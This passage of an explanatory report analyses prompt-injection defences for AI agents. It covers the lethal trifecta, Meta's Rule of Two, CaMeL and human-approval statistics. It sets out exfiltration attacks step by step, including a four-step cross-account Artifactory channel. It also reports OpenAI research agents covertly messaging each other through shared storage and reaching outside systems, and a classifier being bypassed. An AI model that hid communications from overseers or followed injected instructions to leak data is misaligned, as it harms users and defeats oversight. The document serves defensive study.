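Salesforce's list was presumably safe at first, but it became unsafe when a listed domain's registration lapsed. A company that relies on such a list therefore has to keep checking who owns each domain on it. Salesforce corrected the list and blocked the agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

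Antigravity's list was unsafe from the start, because the logging site on it is made for collecting web requests. Developers use such sites to test their programs, which may explain why it was there. In November 2025 Google listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix, so researchers who reported it could not claim a reward.

Claude Cowork's problem is harder to solve by removing an entry from the allowlist. The agent sent the files to Anthropic, but to a different customer's account, and a check on the domain cannot distinguish between customers. The software would also have to check whose key the request contained. Anthropic had some warning, because in 2025 Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the same theft through the same address, the first entry on the allowlist for Claude's code-running environment.

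A shorter allowlist reduces leaks, but it limits the agent's research and the software packages it can fetch. OpenAI adds that strict lists produce frequent warnings, and that people who see too many learn to click through them.

### A shared service behind isolated sandboxes

ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that belongs to one account. Containers had no normal access to the internet and could not contact each other. But code often needs packages, so OpenAI let every container reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published a way to pass data between accounts through this shared copy.

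Artifactory lets its users attach short notes, called properties, to a stored file. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* reports that the credentials in each container, which it needed to fetch packages, were also sufficient to write these notes. Any other container could read them. Check Point used this in four steps:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation or a customised version of ChatGPT. It tells the agent to check a particular note in Artifactory.
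2. From a different account, the attacker writes a command in that note.
3. The victim asks an ordinary question. The agent answers it, reads the command, and retrieves emails from the victim's connected Gmail account.
4. The agent writes the emails into another note, splitting them if they are too long, and the attacker's container reads them.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that in the demonstration all this happened during a single reply, and the visible answer gave no sign of it. The attacker could not choose an account and read its email at will, because the victim first had to open or paste something. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* confirms that OpenAI has since shut down that copy of Artifactory.

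The attacker was outside the victim's account but inside the same infrastructure, so someone who checked only for internet access would have wrongly concluded that these containers could not communicate externally. Isolation from the internet had failed as well. About five months earlier, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had reported a hidden route from ChatGPT's code environment to the public internet.

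The Artifactory notes were also a form of shared write access, since one account's agent could leave text for another's to read. OpenAI had already seen its own research agents do something similar. IlSoftware.it reports that during internal security tests, agents that were not supposed to communicate left each other messages by writing files into Artifactory. They later got it to make internet requests for them, and the activity eventually reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described that incident in August 2026.

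A package store that is read-only for containers would prevent both uses of the notes and files. Little would be lost, because containers don't need write access to fetch packages.

### Private data

An agent can't leak data it can't obtain, so limiting its access to private data protects even against routes out that nobody has discovered yet, as the Artifactory notes once were. But people usually want an agent to work on their own files and messages.

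**Narrow credentials** give the agent access to only what one task needs. In the GitHub exploit, a credential that covered only the public repository would have left the agent with no private data to leak. The user would then have needed a separate credential, and preferably a separate session, for any job involving the private code.

**Separate accounts** limit the damage if a credential leaks. Willison recommends that any keys a programming agent can see belong to accounts with no live data and a strict spending limit. A user could also give an email assistant its own mailbox and forward only the messages it should handle, but that assistant could not look up what a client agreed to last year.

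A company can also keep the credential out of the agent's reach. In SC Media, a security specialist at Sophos describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, the agent writes a web request and a separate program adds the password before sending it. The model never receives the password, but an injection could make the agent address the request to the attacker's server, and the program might send the password there. In the stricter version, the agent can only choose a tool and fill in a few values, and the separate program writes the whole request, with a fixed destination. The specialist found no single project that provided all of this.

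Both versions protect passwords better than they protect other private data. If the tool returns a list of customers, the agent has read the list and can leak it through any channel it has.

**Read limits** block particular files or records. Antigravity's limit failed because it applied to the file-reading tools and not to the file itself. The operating system can enforce a limit on everything the agent runs. According to the Sophos article, a program called nono does this when the agent starts, and most agent products have some form of sandbox but leave it off by default. Read limits may also block legitimate work. For example, a test that needs a database password will fail if the agent's programs cannot read the file that contains it.

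Limiting an agent to its user's permissions gives less protection than it seems to. Cato Networks, a security company, attacked Atlassian's MCP server through a support ticket from an outsider. When an employee asked an AI tool to handle the ticket, the tool followed the instructions in it with the employee's permissions. The agent could read only what the employee could, but the outsider had no right to any of that data.

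### Untrusted content

Excluding untrusted content would stop injections from reaching the model. This is practical for an agent with a small, closed task, such as reformatting files its owner wrote. But most agents are built partly to read what other people have written, and even an internal ticket or a colleague's report can contain an outsider's text.

Filters are meant to remove only the malicious content. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI explains why this often fails. Effective injections increasingly resemble the lies people tell to deceive employees. OpenAI's example is a 2025 email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about staff changes and claimed that the assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular request from the user. Identifying such an email as malicious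 is as hard as detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the facts that would expose it, such as whether the meeting took place or the system existed.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so software limits how much the worker can refund. The equivalent safeguard for an agent lets it read untrusted text but prevents that text from determining the agent's actions.

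Willison proposed a design for this in April 2023, the dual-model pattern. It uses two models and an ordinary program that connects them. The privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email from a supplier, to be sent to the accountant:

1. The privileged model tells the program to fetch the email and store it under a label, say E1.
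2. It asks for a summary of E1. The program gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as S1.
3. The privileged model tells the program to send S1 to the accountant. It has seen only the labels, never the email or the summary.

The privileged model chose the steps without reading the email, so an injection in the email can corrupt the summary but cannot add a step that searches the mailbox or sends a message to someone else.

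The pattern can fail when untrusted text supplies a detail of an action. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a contract to the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one, so the agent follows the same steps but sends the contract to the attacker.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap with CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Special software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their records. Before each tool call, the software checks the records against rules people wrote in advance.

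In the contract example, the record would show that the address came from notes that other people can edit. A rule could allow the email only if the recipient already has access to the contract, and otherwise require the user's approval. This check does not depend on either model detecting the attack.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection, a reduction of about one-twelfth.

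The loss behind that average varies by type of task. CaMeL works well when the user's request determines the steps. It works less well for a request such as "do what this email asks", because the steps are in the email, which the privileged model must not read. A programming agent also has to choose its steps from what it reads most of the time. For example, it reads an error message to decide which file to open, then reads that file to decide what to change.

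CaMeL's guarantee also has limits. Someone has to write the rules for every tool, and a rule that requires approval too often will cause approval fatigue. A false summary can still mislead the user. The researchers acknowledge that an agent's behaviour can reveal a value indirectly, for instance if how many web requests it makes depends on a private number. Paul's attack on Claude exploited a similar signal.

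According to the Sophos article, no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern in 2026, and no version of CaMeL was ready for commercial use. The products named include Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Gemini CLI. All are mainly programming tools, which the design suits least. An assistant that books rooms or pays invoices might lose much less by adopting it.

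### Shared write access

An agent with read-only access to a shared place cannot leave an injection there. Supabase's documentation recommends a read-only setting for its MCP server. That setting would have stopped the theft of access tokens through a support ticket, and would have kept the agent from copying the injection into the database. The agent could still find and explain a wrong record, but it couldn't correct it. Read-only access has to cover every shared place the agent can reach, because an agent that can't write to the database may still be able to edit the wiki.

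**Approval before posting** keeps the agent's ability to write but lets a person check each message. Willison recommends it for the Atlassian case, where the outsider who had filed the ticket could see the agent's replies. How well it works depends on how carefully people check. Willison reports a study in which Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid developers and, partway through each session, showed them a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions.

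Developers may be more careful with their own files than in a paid test, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic alternative. But the command was openly dangerous, and a copied injection may be much harder to spot. In Måløy's attack on Word, the injection was in small white type. An approval screen would at least need to show all the text an agent is about to post, without colours or formatting. It would also need to show messages that look internal, since Copilot Cowork leaked files through messages to its own user.

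**A ban on writing after reading** relies less on anyone's attention. The software marks a session as soon as untrusted content enters it, then blocks the session from writing to places other agents read. The agent can still produce a private draft or an answer on the screen. If the ban works, an injection that reaches one agent can't spread to others without a person's help.

The ban makes the agents most likely to spread an injection much less useful. An email assistant reads a stranger's message in order to answer it, so a strict ban would stop it from sending any reply. A softer version could let the assistant choose from fixed replies, such as accepting or declining a meeting, which have no room for a copied instruction. Any longer reply would wait for the user.

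The mark also has to outlast the session, because an injected instruction saved in memory can return in a new session that isn't marked. The restriction on re-reading in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* covers this case, and a standing warning in SOUL.md might help. Even with both, the agent still needs a limit on where it can write.

A barrier against data theft can leave writing unrestricted. In Lockdown Mode, the administrators of a company's ChatGPT accounts decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to let an app write only if they are confident that only people they trust will see the result, as with an internal wiki open only to staff. This is sensible advice for preventing data theft, which is all the setting is meant to prevent.

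Suppose a company prevents its ChatGPT sessions from sending data outside the company. An employee uploads a supplier's PDF, which contains a self-replicating injection, and asks ChatGPT to update the project's wiki page. If the model follows the injection, it copies it onto the page. A colleague's ChatGPT reads that page while preparing another one and copies the injection there too. The supplier receives no data, but the injection has reached a second agent and can keep spreading through the wiki.

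A developer then asks Codex to build the feature that one of these pages describes. Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex, and the developer has given it network access and a folder of private code. When Codex opens the page, it has all three properties of the trifecta.

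## Using the framing to decide what to deploy

The developer's Codex session gained all three properties by opening a wiki page, and nobody had decided it should have them. A deployment rule requires someone to make that decision in advance. The best-known rule for agents is Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which adapts an older rule for writing web browsers.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

A browser constantly reads files from strangers. If the code that reads them is written in C or C++, a small mistake can let a malicious file corrupt the program's memory and take control of the program. In March 2019, all but about 5 of the 130 most severe public bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, obviously involved memory corruption. The damage is greatest when the code has high privilege, such as being able to do anything the computer's user can do.

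Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* therefore tells developers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe language and high privilege. It gives several ways to remove a property, and most have a rough equivalent for agents:

| Chromium's method | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Write the code in a language that prevents memory errors | None |
| Run the code in a sandbox with few privileges | Narrow credentials and an isolated machine |
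| Prove cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company | Accept only text from known authors |
| Convert the input to a much simpler format before privileged code reads it | Pass on only a number, a date or a choice from a list |

The first row shows the main difference. A safe language largely eliminates memory errors, so browser developers can keep both untrusted input and high privilege. Training a model to resist injections only makes failures rarer, so an agent's owner still has to give up something useful.

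Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve a new feature that has all three properties. Chromium acknowledges that this rule stops developers from shipping some features. Some older code still breaks the rule, including the Windows networking process, which is written in C++ and does not run in a sandbox by default. Agents often get no such review, because users connect the tools themselves.

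### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session, without restarting with an empty context, must not work unsupervised. Either a person has to approve its actions or the developer needs "another reliable means of validation".

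Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam email could make it forward private messages to an attacker. Its developer could remove untrusted input by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, or remove private data by running it in a test environment with no real inbox. The developer could also restrict external communication by limiting it to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. An email assistant is no use without a real inbox, so the developer has to choose between ignoring strangers' messages and restricting replies.

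Meta gives three other examples:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources have returned |
| Web researcher | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and the agent sees little private information beyond the request |
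| Internal programming agent | B and C | Software filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it |

An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Meta's test is whether an attack could get from A through B to C.

On 2 November 2025 Willison wrote that he liked the rule "a lot", because it covers harmful changes as well as theft. He then objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm without access to sensitive data. Making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

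Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply covers cases like the vending machine, since a shop's prices are a sensitive system. But B then depends on judging possible consequences, which is harder to check than a list of permissions. His wording also covers only harm to the agent's own user, so it might miss an agent that spreads an injection through a public forum without harming that user.

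The scope of C is unclear too. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on the post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. If saving a note counts, almost every agent with a memory has property C.

### How much human approval catches

The Rule of Two permits all three properties if a person supervises the agent. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of permission requests, only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid developers refused the dangerous command, while auto mode would have blocked 89%. The developers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

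Anthropic also reports how often the developers and auto mode disagreed, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **The developer approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the developer and auto mode to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The human check therefore added less than one percentage point. Developers also became less careful as requests accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

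Many users of Claude Code don't see most permission requests. A quarter of its interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of the people who use it from the command line have approved commands in advance, in most cases so broadly that the agent can run almost anything.

Approving commands may be harder than checking an email, because the user knows who should receive the email and roughly what it should say. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, though, so the 39% does not measure how many dangers they catch.

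Human approval is therefore a weak basis for Meta's exception if the agent asks for it dozens of times a day. It is more promising if the agent asks only about a few important actions, especially if the person knows in advance what the agent should be doing.

Auto mode might count as Meta's other "reliable means of validation", but Meta sets no threshold for reliability. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. An attacker who had practised against the classifier would probably get more past it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user is then the last check in the sessions where something is most likely to be wrong, although a user who has seen few requests may actually read these.

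### A support agent under three checks

Suppose an online shop plans an agent that reads customers' tickets, looks up their accounts and posts replies. The customer sees the reply on the ticket, and the software saves a copy in an archive that the agent searches when it answers later tickets.

**In the first design, the agent can look up any account.** A ticket is untrusted content, other customers' addresses are private data, and the reply is external communication because the person who filed the ticket reads it. An attacker could file a ticket that makes the agent look up another customer's order and include the address in its reply. The design fails both the trifecta check and the Rule of Two.

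**In the second design, the agent sees only the account of the customer who filed the ticket.** Ordinary software selects the account from the customer's login, so the model can't choose another. An attacker who files a ticket can obtain only details they could already see, which do not count as private data under the trifecta. The shop loses little, though the agent can't, for example, help a customer who asks about a relative's order.

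This works only if the agent can't see staff notes on the account, such as a suspicion of fraud. Replies also need to be plain text, because a customer might paste in a scammer's message that contains an injection. If replies could display images, the injection could send the customer's address to the scammer's server in an image request.

The second design passes the trifecta check but fails the Rule of Two. Meta's definition of B does not depend on what an attacker can already see, so a customer's account counts as private data even when that customer is the attacker. Under Meta's rule, someone would have to approve the replies.

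**In the third design, the agent has no access to accounts** and answers only general questions about deliveries and returns. It has A and C but not B, so it passes both checks. But suppose an attacker submits a ticket instructing the agent to give a false telephone number for refunds and to repeat the whole instruction in its reply. The software archives the reply. When another customer asks about a refund, the agent finds that reply, gives out the false number and writes another copy of the instruction.

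No private data has left the shop, but the injection has spread from one session to the next. The shop could catch this in advance by checking which agents read the places where this one writes. The archive matters more than the attacker's own ticket, which the attacker can already write to. An outsider can't write to the archive directly, so the agent may treat its contents as the shop's own advice.

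**The fourth design combines the second with a restricted archive**, which accepts only replies that staff have written or reviewed. The agent can no longer pass an injection to later sessions by itself.

| Design | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two | Shared write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any account, open archive | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2. Customer's own account, open archive | Passes | Fails without supervision | Fails |
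| 3. No accounts, open archive | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 4. Customer's own account, restricted archive | Passes | Fails without supervision | Passes |

The shop could reasonably deploy the fourth design without approving every reply. The worst likely result is a bad answer to one customer, and approving every reply would remove much of the saving. The third design satisfies Meta's rule but could give many customers a fraudster's telephone number.

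If the shop later lets the agent issue refunds, the trifecta verdict on the fourth design stays the same, but a dishonest customer could now get money from the agent. Meta's demand for supervision would then be justified. If the software limited the size of refunds the agent could issue by itself, as in OpenAI's comparison with human support staff, a person would need to review only the larger ones.

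### Several agents and several sessions

The shop might instead split the first design among three agents. One reads and summarises tickets, another looks up accounts, and the third posts replies. Each agent alone has one of the three properties, but together they can do everything the original agent could. If they pass free text to one another, an injection in a ticket can spread from agent to agent, as it did in Lee and Tiwari's experiment.

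The shop therefore has to assess all the agents that an outsider's text could reach through messages or shared storage. But adding up their properties can be too strict. In a company where many agents use the same wiki, the group will nearly always have all three properties, so this method would forbid almost everything.

A more useful method is to trace the route an injection would take from an outsider to an agent that can obtain private data, and the route the data would take from that agent back to the outsider. Blocking either route prevents the theft. Replication needs a different route, from one agent's output to another's input.

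One way to block the first route is to simplify the input, as Chromium does. The agent that reads tickets could pass on only an eight-digit order number and one of six categories, and ordinary software would reject anything else. Those fields can't hold an injected instruction. An injected instruction could still make the agent choose someone else's order number, so the software would also have to check that the order belongs to the customer.

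Memory creates similar links between sessions. Meta's rule treats an empty context as a fresh start, but a context isn't empty if the agent loads notes from earlier sessions, as ChatGPT did in the ZombieAgent attack.

Memory can also undermine Meta's method of changing properties during a session. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page, loses its ability to communicate externally and then opens internal files. It cannot leak them in that session. But it may save notes containing both the attacker's instruction and the private data, and a later session with web access could load those notes and leak the data.

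When a session loads notes from an earlier one, its owner should assume that it has whatever untrusted content and private data the earlier session had. The owner can relax this assumption if software limits the notes to fixed fields, or if someone has checked them. Clearing the memory prevents this carryover, but the agent then forgets what it learned about the user's preferences.

### How common attacks are and how much they could cost

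The first support design fails the trifecta check whether the shop has 50 customers or five million, and whether attackers target it every day or never. Someone deciding what to deploy also needs a rough idea of how likely a loss is and how large it would be.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as instructions addressed to an AI. Many of these early matches were harmless examples in articles about prompt injection. The Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by purpose, and people reviewed the results.

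Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One was meant to trap agents on a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few aimed at stealing data, and these were unsophisticated. Some others contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to succeed.

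The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many. The search missed unfamiliar wording and most social media. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections, and about 70% were in parts of a page that the browser does not display.

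An agent that opened 100 of these pages a day at random would encounter an injection about once every three years. The researchers also ran 5,200 tests on 13 models, which followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. The highest rates came from smaller models reading plain text. Keeping the web page's structure made the models less likely to follow the instructions.

These figures suggest that an agent reading ordinary web pages currently faces few serious attacks. They are much weaker evidence about an agent reading an inbox or a ticket queue, where an attacker can choose the victim and send the injection directly.

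The shop could estimate its expected loss by multiplying the number of serious attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm a success would do. At ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance, one would succeed every ten years on average. That success could expose many customers' addresses in the first design, while in the fourth an attacker who files a ticket gets only their own address.

The three numbers are hard to estimate and not independent. A larger possible loss attracts more attackers and gives them more reason to prepare, which raises the chance of success. A low rate of attacks on the public web is therefore more reassuring for a recipe assistant than for a bank's support agent.

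The expected loss also has to include harms other than theft, such as deleted files or false payment details, and losses that fall on other people. If the shop's agent spreads a false refund number, the shop's customers lose the money, and a shop that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention.

### What Dots and Muse offer consumers

In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI both launched personal agents that work in the background. Meta's is called Muse, and OpenAI's are called Dots. In normal use, both can have all three properties of the trifecta:

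| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Connected apps and information from earlier conversations | Email, calendar, other connected apps and memory |
| Untrusted content | Web pages and incoming messages | Web pages and incoming messages |
| External communication | Messages and a web browser | Email, online forms and a web browser |
| Main checks | Built-in rules, the user's own rules and a separate check before the agent acts | A separate program that controls internet access, and approval by the user |

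Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When it looks for ways to help without being asked, it can use only read-only tools and can't send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. This removes most ways for data to leave, as long as no read-only tool can contact an attacker's server.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users decide what a dot may do on its own. But *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* (Tom's Guide) warns that a dot may have more access than the user realises, because it can also use apps the user has already connected to ChatGPT.

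On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and let the dots log in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. With the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password, but an injection could still make the dot misuse the account while it is signed in. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce this risk but don't remove it.

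Muse closely resembles the Email-Bot in Meta's rule. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, and the model does not see real passwords. A separate agent called Sentinel controls everything that passes between Muse and the outside world, and Muse can't override it. Meta pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

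By default, Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Users can also let it read their email but not send any. This prevents Muse from leaking data by email, but it still has a browser, so Sentinel has to catch any attempt to leak the user's email through a web request.

Muse therefore relies on the exception in the Rule of Two, with Sentinel and the user as supervisors. The user can weaken that supervision. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says purchases need approval every time, but users can let Muse do other tasks without asking again.

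Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes what happened when Matt Robb, a YouTuber, asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace. Muse wrote a template message that included his home address. Robb had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so Muse sent the address to everyone who made an offer. No attacker was involved, but a standing permission like this would also let an injected message go out without review.

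### Four approaches to deployment

**Willison wants fixed rules that remove one of the three properties.** He thinks this is the only reliable way to prevent data theft, because a determined attacker will look for whatever a probabilistic defence misses. *The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI developers should build in redundancy, as Victorian engineers did when they could not trust their iron. Willison replied that this is the wrong approach to security. Unlike weak iron, an attacker searches for the weakest part of a defence.

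Willison's view hardened after Johann Rehberger got malicious code past auto mode in August 2026. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command. Willison agreed with Rehberger that agents facing possible attackers need a sandbox, restricted network access and monitoring, and should not have access to the user's keys or personal folders. Even so, he has said he gets enormous value from running programming agents with as few restrictions as possible.

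**Anthropic relies more on measured robustness.** *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. People who tire of sandboxes and permission requests may switch off all the checks. Anthropic therefore compares auto mode with how people use its product, and by that standard the approval study and the 720 failed injections both favour auto mode.

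Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

**OpenAI offers its strictest protection to people at higher risk.** Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* quotes the company as saying that the setting is "not intended for everyone". It is for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. Aiming it at them takes account of how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, which the trifecta ignores, and spares other users the inconvenience. But people have to recognise that they are at risk, and an injection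 sent to millions of inboxes will also reach people who don't.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies on several layers of protection and on monitoring all its users for new attacks. Willison likes the monitoring because it could shorten the time a new attack works, but it would not help the first victims. He also worries that the layers create a false sense of security.

**Others accept the combination and try to limit the damage.** Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, observes that companies already run agents with all three properties, and he advises reducing how much an attacker can reach through them. Muse's separate machines and hidden passwords serve the same purpose. OpenAI also recommends designing systems so that successful manipulation has limited effects.

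These positions rest on different answers to two questions. The first is whether low failure rates in tests will hold against attackers who prepare for a particular product. The results for adaptive attacks support Willison's view, although nobody has published such tests for most consumer agents. The second is whether people will keep strict limits switched on, and many probably will not, judging by Anthropic's figures on skipped permission checks.

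The shop can avoid much of this dispute by having ordinary software select the account, which takes little work and is effective whether or not the model follows injected instructions. A Muse or Dots user has a harder choice, because an agent that can't read strangers' messages, see private information or contact anyone outside can't do much of what these products are advertised to do. The user can still connect a separate mailbox instead of the main one, refuse the agent standing permission to send messages, and keep the bank account disconnected.
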